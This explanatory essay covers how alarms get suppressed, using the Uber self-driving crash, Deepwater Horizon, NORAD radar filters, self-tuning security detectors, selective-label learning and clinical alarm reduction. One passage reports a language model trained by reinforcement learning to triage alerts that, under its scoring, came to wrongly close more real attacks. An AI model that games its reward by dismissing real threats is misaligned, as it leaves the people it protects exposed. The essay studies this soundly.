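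The system lost more time earlier in the sequence. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the software discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking towards the car's lane. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A better detector might have saved her even with the one-second delay.

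Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber said it did this to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the NTSB's preliminary report, quoted in Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018). Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking system on, varying how Herzberg walked. According to the NTSB, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 runs and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself, but they suggest that switching off the backup did more harm than the delay.

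Streetsblog also relays a report from two anonymous sources at Uber that the company had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. Uber was hurrying to carry paying passengers in Arizona by the end of the year, and passengers dislike sudden stops. The sources may be right about the tuning, but the NTSB's timeline is much stronger evidence.

### Deepwater Horizon: an alarm that didn't wake the crew

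The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Three months later, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that its general alarm had been "inhibited". According to Reuters' *Key rig alarm disabled before blast* (2010), Williams said managers didn't want false alarms to wake the crew at night. The alarm had been inhibited for a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010).

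The "disabled" gas detectors could still detect gas. The Coast Guard's report, quoted in gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, says that inhibited detectors still reported gas to a control panel but did not set off the alarm. People at the panel could see a warning, but the rest of the crew would hear one only if somebody at the panel decided to sound it.

This has some merit, because steam from a shower could set off a detector in a cabin, and a drilling crew woken every night will make mistakes during the day. But a real gas cloud leaves very little time for a person to confirm it and press a button. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* notes that Transocean, the rig's owner, produced part of an April inspection report on the detectors and statements from crew members who had heard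 alarms. Given this disagreement, it would be wrong to say that the inhibited alarm caused any particular death.

### What American radars had been filtering out

In early February 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States and Canada. NORAD, the two countries' joint air defence command, then made its radar filters less strict, and within days American fighter jets shot down three more objects.

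Radar picks up birds, clouds and other things nobody needs to intercept, so its software discards returns below a certain speed, using settings called *velocity gates*. It can also filter by size and altitude. General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, said that showing everything from zero speed up to 100 would produce far more information, according to DefenseScoop. Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian general, says in PBS NewsHour's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that unfiltered data can overwhelm operators, so they filter out whatever isn't relevant to the threats they expect.

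A balloon drifts with the wind, so a filter meant for fast aircraft and missiles can easily discard it. *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command* (Erickson, 2023) summarises a briefing on four earlier balloons that NORAD hadn't detected in real time and that American intelligence agencies identified only later, from other sources. The speed filter may not explain all four, since a balloon can be hard to detect for other reasons.

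FlightGlobal reports that after the change, the radars showed objects that NORAD had previously filtered out. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the improved radar settings "may at least partly explain" the increase in detections. Operators were also looking much harder than before, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from the filter change alone.

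The new settings may also have caused three false alarms in three days, and the country fired missiles at all three objects. John Kirby of the National Security Council said there was no indication that any of them was conducting surveillance, in a briefing transcribed in CNN's *Adm. John Kirby Gives Briefing On Chinese Spy Balloon* (2023). The government shot them down because it couldn't rule out surveillance and because they might endanger aircraft.

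### Who set the rule, and who knew about it

Milford Haven, Marshall and the Third Coast spill were failures to use information that people already had. In the other four cases somebody had written a rule that withheld or delayed information:

| Case | Who set the rule | Who knew about it | How the loss came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guam altitude warnings | The FAA | The FAA staff responsible for the change | Investigators examined the radar facility after the crash |
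| Uber's one-second delay | Uber's engineers | The engineers; the car gave the driver no sign that a delay had begun | Investigators reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data |
| Deepwater Horizon's general alarm | Rig managers, according to Williams | Williams and the supervisors to whom he reported it | Williams testified at a public hearing |
| Radar speed filters | NORAD | Commanders and radar operators | Intelligence agencies found earlier balloons, and NORAD then changed the filters |

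None of these rules was secret, and each made sense to the people who set it. But a pilot approaching Guam could not tell from the cockpit whether the controllers' warning system was quiet because the aircraft was safe or because the FAA had switched the warnings off. A worker asleep on the rig could reasonably assume that gas would set off the alarm. They had neither advantage of the students in Dixon's joystick experiment, who made up for missed alarms because they knew to expect them and had a gauge to check.

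Williams knew the alarm was inhibited and reported it to supervisors, who replied that the orders were to leave it that way. So telling people about a suppressed alarm isn't enough if nobody with the authority to restore it has to give a reason for keeping it off.

Three of the four rules came to public attention only after people had died and officials had investigated the system, so these cases are a poor guide to how often such rules do harm. Nobody has counted the altitude warnings that other airports inhibited without a crash, or the pointless emergency stops that Uber's delay prevented. A rule can also suppress real warnings unnoticed for years if none of them precedes a disaster. NORAD found out what its filters had been removing by loosening them and checking what appeared, but only after a balloon had drifted across the country in full view of people on the ground.

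## Why a tuner that learns from handled alarms drifts towards silence

Few tuners do what NORAD did with its radars and check what they have filtered out. Most learn from *handled alarms*, which are alarms that sounded and that somebody then marked as true or false. A security team may have many thousands of these on record, so they are the obvious data for deciding what to cut.

However, the extra false alarms from a threshold that is too low are in these records by the end of the day, while the events missed because a threshold is too high usually aren't there at all. The tuner therefore has plenty of evidence for raising the threshold and almost none for lowering it, so the threshold tends to rise over many rounds of tuning.

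### Six monthly changes

The earlier detector examines 10,000 events a day, 10 of them real, with a threshold of 1.5. Suppose managers want at least one alarm in five to be true. Each month a tuner calculates precision from the analysts' verdicts and raises the threshold by 0.25 until precision exceeds 20%.

| Changes so far | Threshold | False alarms a day | Precision | Sensitivity | Missed events a day |
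|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 667 | 1.4% | 93% | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 400 | 2.2% | 89% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 227 | 3.6% | 84% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 122 | 6% | 77% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 62 | 10% | 69% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 2.75 | 30 | 17% | 60% | 4.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 13 | 27% | 50% | 5.0 |

Precision improves with every change. By the end, the team gets about 18 alarms a day instead of 677, and more than a quarter of them are true. But the detector now misses half of all real events. The tuner can calculate the number of false alarms and the precision from its records, but not the values in the last two columns.

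The trade-off also gets worse as the tuner keeps making changes. The first change removes 267 false alarms a day and loses one true alarm every two or three days. The last removes only 16 false alarms a day and loses one true alarm a day.

A more careful tuner could have detected this. Just before the last change, alarms scoring between 2.75 and 3.0 still sounded and got verdicts, and about one in 17 was true. The tuner didn't take this into account because its rule used only overall precision. After the change, events in that range no longer get verdicts, so if attackers switch to a method that scores 2.9, the attacks won't appear in the records.

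True alarms also fall, from about 280 a month to 150. If real events vary randomly around ten a day, each monthly drop is small enough to be chance, so somebody would have to compare the last month with the first to notice the decline. Even then, the drop might mean that attacks had become rarer.

Many teams have far fewer true alarms to count. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large organisation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, a team with 10,000 alerts a month has about one true alarm among them. It could lose half of its true alarms and not be able to tell for a year or more.

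### Apples, bail and loans

Computer scientists call this kind of one-sided feedback *apple tasting*, after *Apple tasting* by Long, Helmbold and Littlestone (2000). *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes the original puzzle, in which a learner in a packing plant looks at apples one at a time and decides from each one's appearance whether to taste it. Only tasting shows whether the apple is good. A learner who tastes too many bad apples soon finds out, but one who wrongly rejects every apple with a brown spot never learns that some were fine. Raising an alarm is like tasting, because it leads someone to check.

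Learning is still possible with one-sided feedback. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) summarises what theorists have proved about the best possible learner when some rule available to it is right about every apple. In the easiest problems, the number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit however many apples there are. In the hardest, mistakes grow in proportion to the number of apples, T. In between, they grow roughly like √T, so a million apples would lead to roughly a thousand mistakes, and the error rate shrinks towards zero. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves a slightly weaker guarantee for learners that make no random choices.

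These learners do well because they are built for the problem and taste some apples they expect to be bad in order to learn, a step the monthly tuner lacks. The guarantees also count every mistake equally, so they are less reassuring for alarms. The 10,000-event detector examines 3.65 million events a year, and the square root of that is about 1,900. Since only 3,650 of those events are real, a learner could make 1,900 mistakes by missing about half of them.

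Devale and colleagues studied a version in which the learner chooses the order of the apples. This helps with some problems, but with others the number of mistakes still grows like √T or T.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the second formal version, using bail as its example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only released defendants can fail to return to court. The court records used to train or test a prediction model therefore contain outcomes only for the people judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of defendants.

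Doctors have known about a closely related problem since at least 1983. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that they call it *verification bias*, which distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when only some patients have the definitive test. The defibrillator studies that used recordings from survivors had much the same problem.

An alarm tuner has one advantage over the judge, because a missed intrusion still happens and may leave traces that somebody can look for. A detained defendant never gets the chance to skip court, so there is no outcome to find.

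Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining on selected cases can make a model much worse. In a loan version of their example, every applicant would repay, but the lender's model slightly favours a feature that one in ten of them has. The lender lends only to that tenth, and they all repay. When the lender retrains the model on those loans, the preference for that feature jumps to the highest value the model allows, although the correct value is zero. This happens even if the applicants never change their behaviour.

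The example is deliberately extreme and uses a very simple model in which favouring one group means marking down the other. But the same thing could happen with alarms. If a detector flagged one kind of attack and missed another that was nine times as common, all its alarms could be true while its sensitivity was 10%. Retraining on those alarms would strengthen the pattern.

### When staff numbers set the threshold

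Limited analyst capacity also pushes thresholds up, as one-sided records do. A team that can investigate 69 alarms a day has good reason to choose the threshold that produces 69, which is 2.5 in the example. Suppose the company grows to ten times its size, with ten times as many events of both kinds, and hires no more analysts. To keep the queue at 69, the tuner must raise the threshold to about 3.4. Precision rises from 10% to 50%, which looks excellent, but sensitivity falls from 69% to about 35%. The company now misses about 65 real events a day instead of three.

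Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a similar fall in a more realistic simulation of a large cloud company, which was based on Google's public descriptions of its systems and included 26 types of attack. Canale measured how many attacks each detection system could find without exceeding ten false alarms a day. When the number of people and the amount of traffic grew tenfold, the share of attacks found by one of the better systems fell from 62% to 32%.

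A limit on alarms is still sensible if the alternative is a queue that nobody finishes, because an unread alarm protects no one. But managers can see from a growing backlog that the team is too small, and raising the threshold hides that shortage. Targets for reducing the number of alarms have a similar flaw, because switching off a useful alarm also counts towards them.

### Hurried verdicts become training data

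The example so far assumes that the analysts' verdicts are correct. In practice, a tired analyst with 600 alarms to clear will close some real attacks as false alarms. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that a closed alert may receive no further review, so the mistake can stay in the records permanently.

Suppose analysts wrongly close three in ten true alarms. At a threshold of 3.0, the true precision is 27%, but the tuner calculates 19% from the verdicts and raises the threshold once more, to 3.25. Sensitivity falls to 40%, so four of the ten real events each day now raise an alarm, and the analysts recognise about three of them. The analysts' mistakes therefore lose real events both directly, when they close true alarms, and indirectly, when the tuner uses those closures as a reason to raise the threshold.

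Random mistakes like these affect every kind of alarm equally, but mistakes about a single program may do more damage, because a model can learn to ignore that program. If a tuner had learned from the first week of the 3CX attack, many of its examples would have shown people treating a correct alert as a false positive.

*REFINE* (2026) describes a triage system that updates itself from analysts' decisions to escalate or dismiss alerts. It treats these decisions as the organisation's judgement, which depends on factors such as its tolerance for risk, and allows for the fact that two analysts can reasonably disagree about the same alert. This is a fair way to learn a team's preferences, but it doesn't show whether the team was right, so a system that agreed perfectly with its analysts would also repeat their mistakes.

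### Baselines that learn a fault as normal

Many monitoring tools learn what is normal from recent data instead of using a fixed threshold. They raise an alarm when a reading departs from normal. This cuts false alarms when the normal level changes for harmless reasons, such as a shop's website getting busier in December. But if a fault develops slowly, the tool can learn the faulty readings as normal.

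Suppose a tool raises an alarm when a server's response time is more than 20% above its average over the previous ten days, and a fault makes the server 2% slower each day. Each day's response time is about 11% above the ten-day average, so the alarm never sounds. After 90 days, the server takes nearly six times as long to respond. A fixed threshold 20% above the original response time would have triggered the alarm on the tenth day.

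Microsoft sells a more sophisticated version of this idea in Azure Monitor, its tool for watching cloud systems. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* acknowledges the limitation to customers: "Slow behavior changes probably won't trigger an alert." Redmond Magazine's *Redmond Dispatch* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since extended these self-setting thresholds to alerts based on log searches.

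Sudden faults can distort a baseline too, if they last long enough. Microsoft acknowledged in *Generally available* (2022) that after a long outage, thresholds "could have been affected for a long period of time." It added a feature that detects prolonged outages and excludes them from the training data. That should help with faults the tool can detect, but a fault that grows too slowly to trigger an alert could still get into the baseline.

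An attacker can do this on purpose. The classic demonstration is *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), which studied a detector for floods of malicious traffic on Abilene, an American research network. The detector learned the main patterns in how traffic normally varied, and raised an alarm when too much of the current traffic didn't fit them. Each week it retrained on the previous week's data, after removing anything it had flagged.

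The simulated attacker planned to send a flood along one route. For several weeks beforehand, the attacker added junk traffic to that route, a little more each week, so that the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal. The detector removed the junk it detected from its training data, but the rest stayed in and made the next week's detector more tolerant.

With clean data, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. After three weeks in which traffic on the route grew by 5% a week, it missed half. With 15% growth a week, it missed more than 70%. To make it miss half in a single week, the attacker would have needed to add about 18% to the traffic, which somebody is more likely to notice.

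Rubinstein and colleagues tested the one-week attack on real traffic, but generated steady synthetic traffic for the longer attack because the real network changed too much from week to week for the detector to work reliably. They also built a detector based on medians, which a few extreme values can't shift far, and it resisted the poisoning they tested much better.

Newer detectors have related problems. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that detectors which learn continually often store old examples and reuse them at every update, so one corrupted batch can affect all later versions. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) tested detectors on simulated robots whose sensors or surroundings gradually changed. Below a critical rate of change, the robot's internal model absorbed the drift and no detector raised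 an alarm. At somewhat higher rates, a one-legged hopping robot typically fell within about 30 steps, before the detectors had the roughly 50 steps of data they needed to raise an alarm.

### When the drift doesn't happen

The argument depends on misses staying hidden, but they often come to light. If a bank's fraud detector misses a stolen card, the cardholder will probably complain when the statement arrives. A tuner that receives those complaints learns about misses as well as false alarms, although it may still undercount the misses.

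The delay also matters. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a data breach. A tuner that made one change a month would finish all six changes in the example before the company had contained a typical breach that began on the first day.

In some systems, people check what the software rejects. ShailyGoel (2025), in *How Microsoft Defender Experts uses AI to cut through the noise*, describes a Microsoft service whose model learned from hundreds of thousands of past investigations. The model compares each new incident with old ones and marks some as noise, but an analyst still checks everything it marks. If the analysts check properly, they will label any attacks the model mistook for noise, and the drift shouldn't occur. Microsoft reports that the system handles half of the noise with "100% precision", meaning that everything it marked as noise really was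 noise. That is the company's own figure, and a busy analyst might agree with the model too quickly. Checking a random sample of rejected events, which a later section covers, takes less work and also provides such labels.

A better objective can also stop the drift. Suppose the monthly tuner counts one missed event as equal to 100 false alarms. It would make the first three changes, because each removes more than 100 false alarms for every true one it loses. The fourth removes only about 73 for every true one, so the tuner would stop at a threshold of 2.25, with a sensitivity of 77% instead of 50%. Letting the original tuner lower the threshold as well as raise it would help little. The tuner would settle near 20% precision, and the detector would still miss about 44% of real events.

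To account for missed warnings, a tuner needs an estimate of the risk in cases where it has no outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows that when outcomes are available only for selected cases, the same data fit a range of possible risks, and collecting more outcomes narrows the range. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest assigning each case without an outcome something close to the worst plausible one. In their lending simulation, this worked nearly as well as having every outcome.

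The price also has to be high enough. Canale trained a small language model to triage alerts using *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model so that it gives more of the answers that score well. Closing a false alarm scored 1 point, and sending it to an analyst scored 0. Closing a real attack cost 1 point, and sending it to an analyst scored 0.5. If the chance that an alert is a real attack is p, the average scores are:

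closing = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to an analyst = 0.5p

Closing an alert scores better whenever p, the probability that it is a real attack, is below 0.4. A model that maximised its score would therefore close an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack.

Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had never seen. Afterwards, it closed 43% to 86% of them across six runs. One-sided feedback can't explain the increase, because the simulation supplied the right answer for every alert. Canale thinks the scoring is a likely cause but couldn't confirm it.

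Making the penalty for wrongly closing an attack five times as large gave mixed results, partly because the training method rescales the scores of different answers to the same alert, which can cancel out a larger penalty. When the model had already seen every type of attack, the same kind of training reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16% in a single run. So reward training doesn't always make a model wrongly close more attacks, but anyone using it should test the result on unfamiliar attacks.

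People can also adjust thresholds towards more alarms because they fear blame for a missed event. A tuner that uses only its alarm records has no such pressure unless someone builds it in.

### What has happened in live systems

The evidence that automated tuners drift towards silence comes mostly from mathematics and simulation. The loan example is a proof about an invented population, the monthly tuner is an arithmetic example, and Canale's company is simulated. Rubinstein's one-week attack used traffic from a real network, but the attacks were simulated.

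Microsoft's admission about outages, the clearest evidence from a live product, confirms that a self-setting threshold can learn a fault as normal. The company didn't say how often this happened or whether customers missed anything as a result. The exclusions and inhibited alarms in earlier sections show a related failure, in which people, rather than an automatic tuner, silenced real warnings without noticing.

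Some evidence points the other way. *CORTEX* cites a system called AACT, which imitates analysts and closes harmless alerts automatically. It reportedly reduced workloads while rarely closing alerts it shouldn't have. This is encouraging, but a low error rate is weaker evidence if errors are judged only against the analysts' own verdicts.

There are few field studies. Of the 87 main studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed, only a small number tested a system in production. They list "suppression drift" as a risk, but they also found that the full loop, in which analysts' verdicts automatically change the detector's settings, is only partly built. But software that learns from alerts is already widespread. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes a tool that had made millions of recommendations to thousands of customers,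 including judgments on whether an incident was a false positive.

An operator whose detector had drifted would have few records to show it, so the lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that drift is rare, and no evidence that it is common. To find out, someone would have to follow a self-tuning system for months and keep checking the events it had stopped reporting.

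## Choosing how to cut false alarms, and which alarms to leave alone

Raising the threshold is only one way to cut false alarms, and it should be one of the last to try. Some other methods lose no real events, and with most of them it is easier to find out what they lost. A sensible order is:

| Method | What it saves | Which real events it can lose | How the loss would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the sensor or data | Alarms from loose contacts and bad readings | None, if the repair works | Gaps or flat stretches in the recording |
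| Remove duplicate alarms | Repeats about one continuing problem | A new event that looks like a repeat | Two events on record but only one alarm |
| Fit limits to the patient or machine | Alarms for readings that are normal in that case | A slow decline, if the limits follow it | Limits that keep moving in one direction |
| Improve the detector | Alarms for harmless events that look real | Unusual real events | Known events that the new version scores low |
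| Add a delay | Alarms that would stop by themselves | Short events, and the first part of long ones | Later responses |
| Require two signals to agree | Alarms from a fault in one sensor | Events that only one sensor picks up | Recordings in which only one signal crossed its limit |
| Raise the threshold | The weakest alarms | Real events with weak evidence | Only if someone checks below the threshold |
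| Send the alarm elsewhere | Interruptions for the first team | Events that the new recipient doesn't answer | Alarms with no reply |
| Let a model or agent filter | Alarms it judges harmless | Events it misjudges, perhaps many of one kind | Filtered alarms that later turn out to be real |

The order is only a rough guide. A well-tested model can miss fewer real events than a crude delay, but it comes last because people can't easily predict which events it will misclassify.

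### Loose sensors and repeated alarms

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* covers 562 patients over four weeks at a women's hospital in Helsinki. A detached heart-monitor lead or pulse oximeter probe caused 44% of the alarms. Staff may have removed some of these sensors on purpose, for instance at the end of an operation. Securing the sensors, and pausing the monitor when nobody needs it, would prevent many of these alarms without changing any alarm limits. Hiding the alarms would be a mistake, because a monitor can't detect low oxygen while the probe is off.

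Whether removing duplicates is safe depends on what counts as a duplicate. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring*, replayed records of intensive care stays hour by hour. A simple threshold rule caught 84.6% of 175 episodes of worsening organ function, but raised about 45 alarms for each episode it caught. Blocking repeats for 12 hours cut this to about six, but the rule then caught only 69.7% of episodes. A fixed block can't distinguish a patient who is still ill from one who has become worse.

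The AI agent that Yang and colleagues built also blocks repeat alarms, but it allows a new one if the problem worsens or returns. That exception is worth copying even in a system without AI. The agent caught 71.4% of the episodes, with 2.6 alarms for each.

### Limits that suit the patient

Two of the Helsinki operating rooms, used mainly for caesarean sections, had their monitors on a setting designed for heart patients. The setting produced 382 extra alarms, 92% of which lasted less than ten seconds. Switching to the ordinary setting would remove these alarms, and anyone can check that the heart setting doesn't suit most patients in those rooms. Real events could be missed in the occasional patient with heart disease, so someone would have to turn the heart setting back on for her.

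Letting software adjust the limits is riskier. Kim, Kung and colleagues (*From Days to Minutes*, 2026) used 500 past readings of blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight that chronically ill patients had taken at home. Three clinicians rated each reading, and a majority agreed on a rating for 467 of them, including 104 rated as needing a response within a day. Fixed limits caught 102 of the 104. Personal limits that adjusted to each patient's previous 30 days caught only 19, because readings that had been bad for weeks counted as normal for that patient.

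### What a delay costs

Delaying an alarm can help the detector as well as the staff, because the detector gets more data. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a 2015 competition to filter alarms for life-threatening heart rhythms. The winning programs removed 88% of false alarms and 8% of true ones. With 30 more seconds of recording, they removed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly the harm would occur. Longer delays in defibrillators spared patients treatment for rhythms that stopped by themselves, whereas Uber's one-second delay used up most of the time its car had left before the crash.

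The Helsinki analysis estimated how far slightly looser limits and a ten-second delay would cut three common alarms:

| Alarm | Change of limit | Cut from new limit | Cut from delay | Cut from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low systolic blood pressure | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heartbeat | 40 to 35 beats per minute | 82% | 55% | 97% |

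The published text gives 8% instead of 82% for the new heartbeat limit, which must be a misprint. In the study's data, 164 of the 199 alarms, or 82%, began above 35 beats per minute. Cuts of 8% and 55% also couldn't add up to 97%.

The study calls these figures "hypothetical maximums". The researchers knew each reading when the alarm began, but not how far it fell afterwards. If a patient's oxygen set off the alarm at 89% and then fell to 84%, the new limit of 88% would only make the alarm sound later. Some of the alarms that lasted under ten seconds may also have ended because a nurse acknowledged them, and a delay wouldn't have prevented those.

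The researchers didn't observe the patients either, so they couldn't tell which removed alarms mattered. They cite a survey in which the limits anaesthesiologists considered reasonable averaged 88% for oxygen, 86 mmHg for blood pressure and 48 beats per minute for heart rate. The looser oxygen limit matches the survey, but the other two new limits are further from it than the old ones were. The researchers reasonably prefer the delay to the new limits.

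A study of much longer delays shows that they can suppress real warnings. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* (van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2021) used recordings from 39 patients on a surgical ward in Amsterdam. A wearable patch measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes, and the system raised an alarm after seven abnormal readings in a row, or about 14 minutes. The patients had 18 complications during monitoring, such as pneumonia and leaks from surgical joins.

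The researchers then simulated other settings on the same recordings. Requiring 12 abnormal readings instead of seven cut alarms from 0.49 to 0.25 per patient per day, or about 40 fewer in total, but the number of complications with a related alarm fell from 11 (61%) to nine (50%). Limits based on each patient's first 24 hours caught 78% of complications but nearly quadrupled the alarms.

With only 18 complications, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. The researchers also couldn't verify how many events the system had missed. They found complications by reading patient records, so a problem that staff never wrote down couldn't count as a miss.

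Combining the longer delay with higher limits in the daytime and after surgery caught 72% of complications, more than the original settings. This result is particularly hard to explain because each of these changes makes an alarm less likely to trigger. The cause may be the system's rule against repeat alarms. With looser limits, one long alarm can end and a new one can start closer to the complication, where the study counts it as true. Another study should reproduce this result before anyone adopts the combination.

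### Requiring two signals to agree

A heart monitor can read both the heart's electrical signal and the pulse from a finger probe. If the electrical signal suggests the heart has stopped but the finger probe still shows a pulse, the alarm is probably false, and a loose electrode may be the cause. Requiring both signals to cross their limits removes such false alarms, but a weak signal from either sensor can then block a real one.

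Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, tested this on recordings from the 2015 competition, using simple monitors that they wrote themselves:

| Alarm | True alarms kept, electrical signal only | True alarms kept, both signals | False alarms kept, electrical signal only | False alarms kept, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped heart | 88% | 65% | 52% | 4.5% |
| Extremely slow heartbeat | 85% | 56% | 42% | 0% |
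| Extremely fast heartbeat | 82% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The rule removed nearly all the false alarms for a stopped heart, but it missed about a third of the true ones. It did worst on fast heartbeats because the finger signal is least reliable at high heart rates. The monitor needed 17 fast beats in a row, and each recording window lasted ten seconds, so missing a single pulse in the middle could block the alarm.

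The recordings included only five false alarms for a fast heartbeat, so the drop from 40% to 20% is a drop from two alarms to one. An observed rate of one in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The sensitivity figures are also rough, because the whole collection has only 231 true alarms, spread over five types. A commercial monitor with better pulse detection might lose far fewer true alarms.

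The study, which was mainly about tampering, also found that an attacker who replaced two seconds of the finger signal with an older segment suppressed 38% of the alarms that the two-signal monitor would otherwise have raised. The same attack had no effect on the monitor that used only the electrical signal. When the two signals disagree, a safer rule would send a lower-priority request to check the sensor, so that someone still looks at the patient.

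Combining signals into one score is a gentler way to cut false alarms, but it may not help much. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues, 2023) compared a combined hourly score with separate alarms for each vital sign in 46 surgical patients, 14 of whom had complications. The separate alarms caught 87% of complications with two alarms per patient per day. The combined score caught 80% at the same alarm rate, or 67% at 1.2 alarms per patient per day.

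### How much worse is a missed event?

To set a threshold sensibly, someone has to compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a missed event. Suppose a detector estimates a probability *p* that an event is real. A false alarm costs C_false, and a miss costs C_miss, meaning the extra harm compared with catching the event. Raising an alarm has an average cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Staying silent has an average cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is therefore the better choice when

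p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which is the same as

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The general principle, from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the chance that it is real exceeds 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.2%. It should therefore raise even an alarm that is 99.7% likely to be false.

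This cut-off applies to the weakest alarm, not the average one. In the earlier example of 10,000 events a day, a cost ratio of 500 puts the best threshold at about 1.73. The weakest alarms there have a 0.2% chance of being real, but precision overall is about 2%. Other ratios give very different thresholds:

| One miss is as bad as | Best threshold | False alarms a day | Missed events a day |
|---|---|---|---|
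| 1,000 false alarms | 1.5 | 667 | 0.7 |
| 500 false alarms | 1.73 | 417 | 1.0 |
| 50 false alarms | 2.5 | 62 | 3.1 |

People disagree about the ratio partly because false alarms and misses affect them differently. Nurses and analysts deal with most of the interruptions, while patients and customers suffer most of the harm from misses. Patients suffer from false alarms too. *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* lists lost sleep, stress and longer hospital stays among the possible effects.

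A person's choices can also reveal the ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling this threshold "preference", since two well-informed patients can choose differently. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) focused on thresholds from 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral at 5%, and 2.3 times as bad at 30%.

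Alarm fatigue complicates the rule because the harm from one false alarm depends on how many others there are. Suppose a team receives ten true alarms a day, and every 100 extra false alarms make it ignore one more true alarm in a hundred. Each extra false alarm then causes an average of 0.001 more misses. If a miss does 500 times as much harm as the time lost to a false alarm, fatigue increases the harm from each false alarm by half, and the cut-off rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. The effect could be much larger if the team is already overwhelmed, or close to zero in a quiet system, so a cut-off that is right for one ward may be wrong for a busier one with identical patients.

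The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds become unreliable when a model is overconfident. Probabilities are hard to check at 0.2%, since only about two in 1,000 such events should be real. If an AI agent gives an alert a 0.1% chance of being an attack, it would take thousands of similar alerts with known outcomes to tell whether the true figure is 0.1% or 1%.

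### Filters built on AI models

Doctors already use AI to filter the recordings that implanted heart monitors send to a clinic. *Implantable cardiac monitors* (Bisignani, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) tested one filter on 61,517 recordings from 368 patients. It removed 42.8% of them, which would cut review time from 83 to 48 minutes per patient per year. Three physicians then judged a sample of 2,000 recordings. The filter had removed 15 of the 708 real arrhythmias in the sample. After adjusting for how common each type was, the loss was about 2.6%.

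Of the 15 patients affected, 12 had another recording of the same arrhythmia that the filter kept, either earlier or within three days. The filter also does not screen recordings that patients trigger themselves when they feel unwell. A similar filter, described in *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*, kept all 1,004 true detections of atrial fibrillation and removed 183 of 252 false ones. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, which covers 140 American clinics, used unnecessary alerts, workload and staffing costs as its primary outcomes, none of which would reveal a real arrhythmia that the filter had removed.

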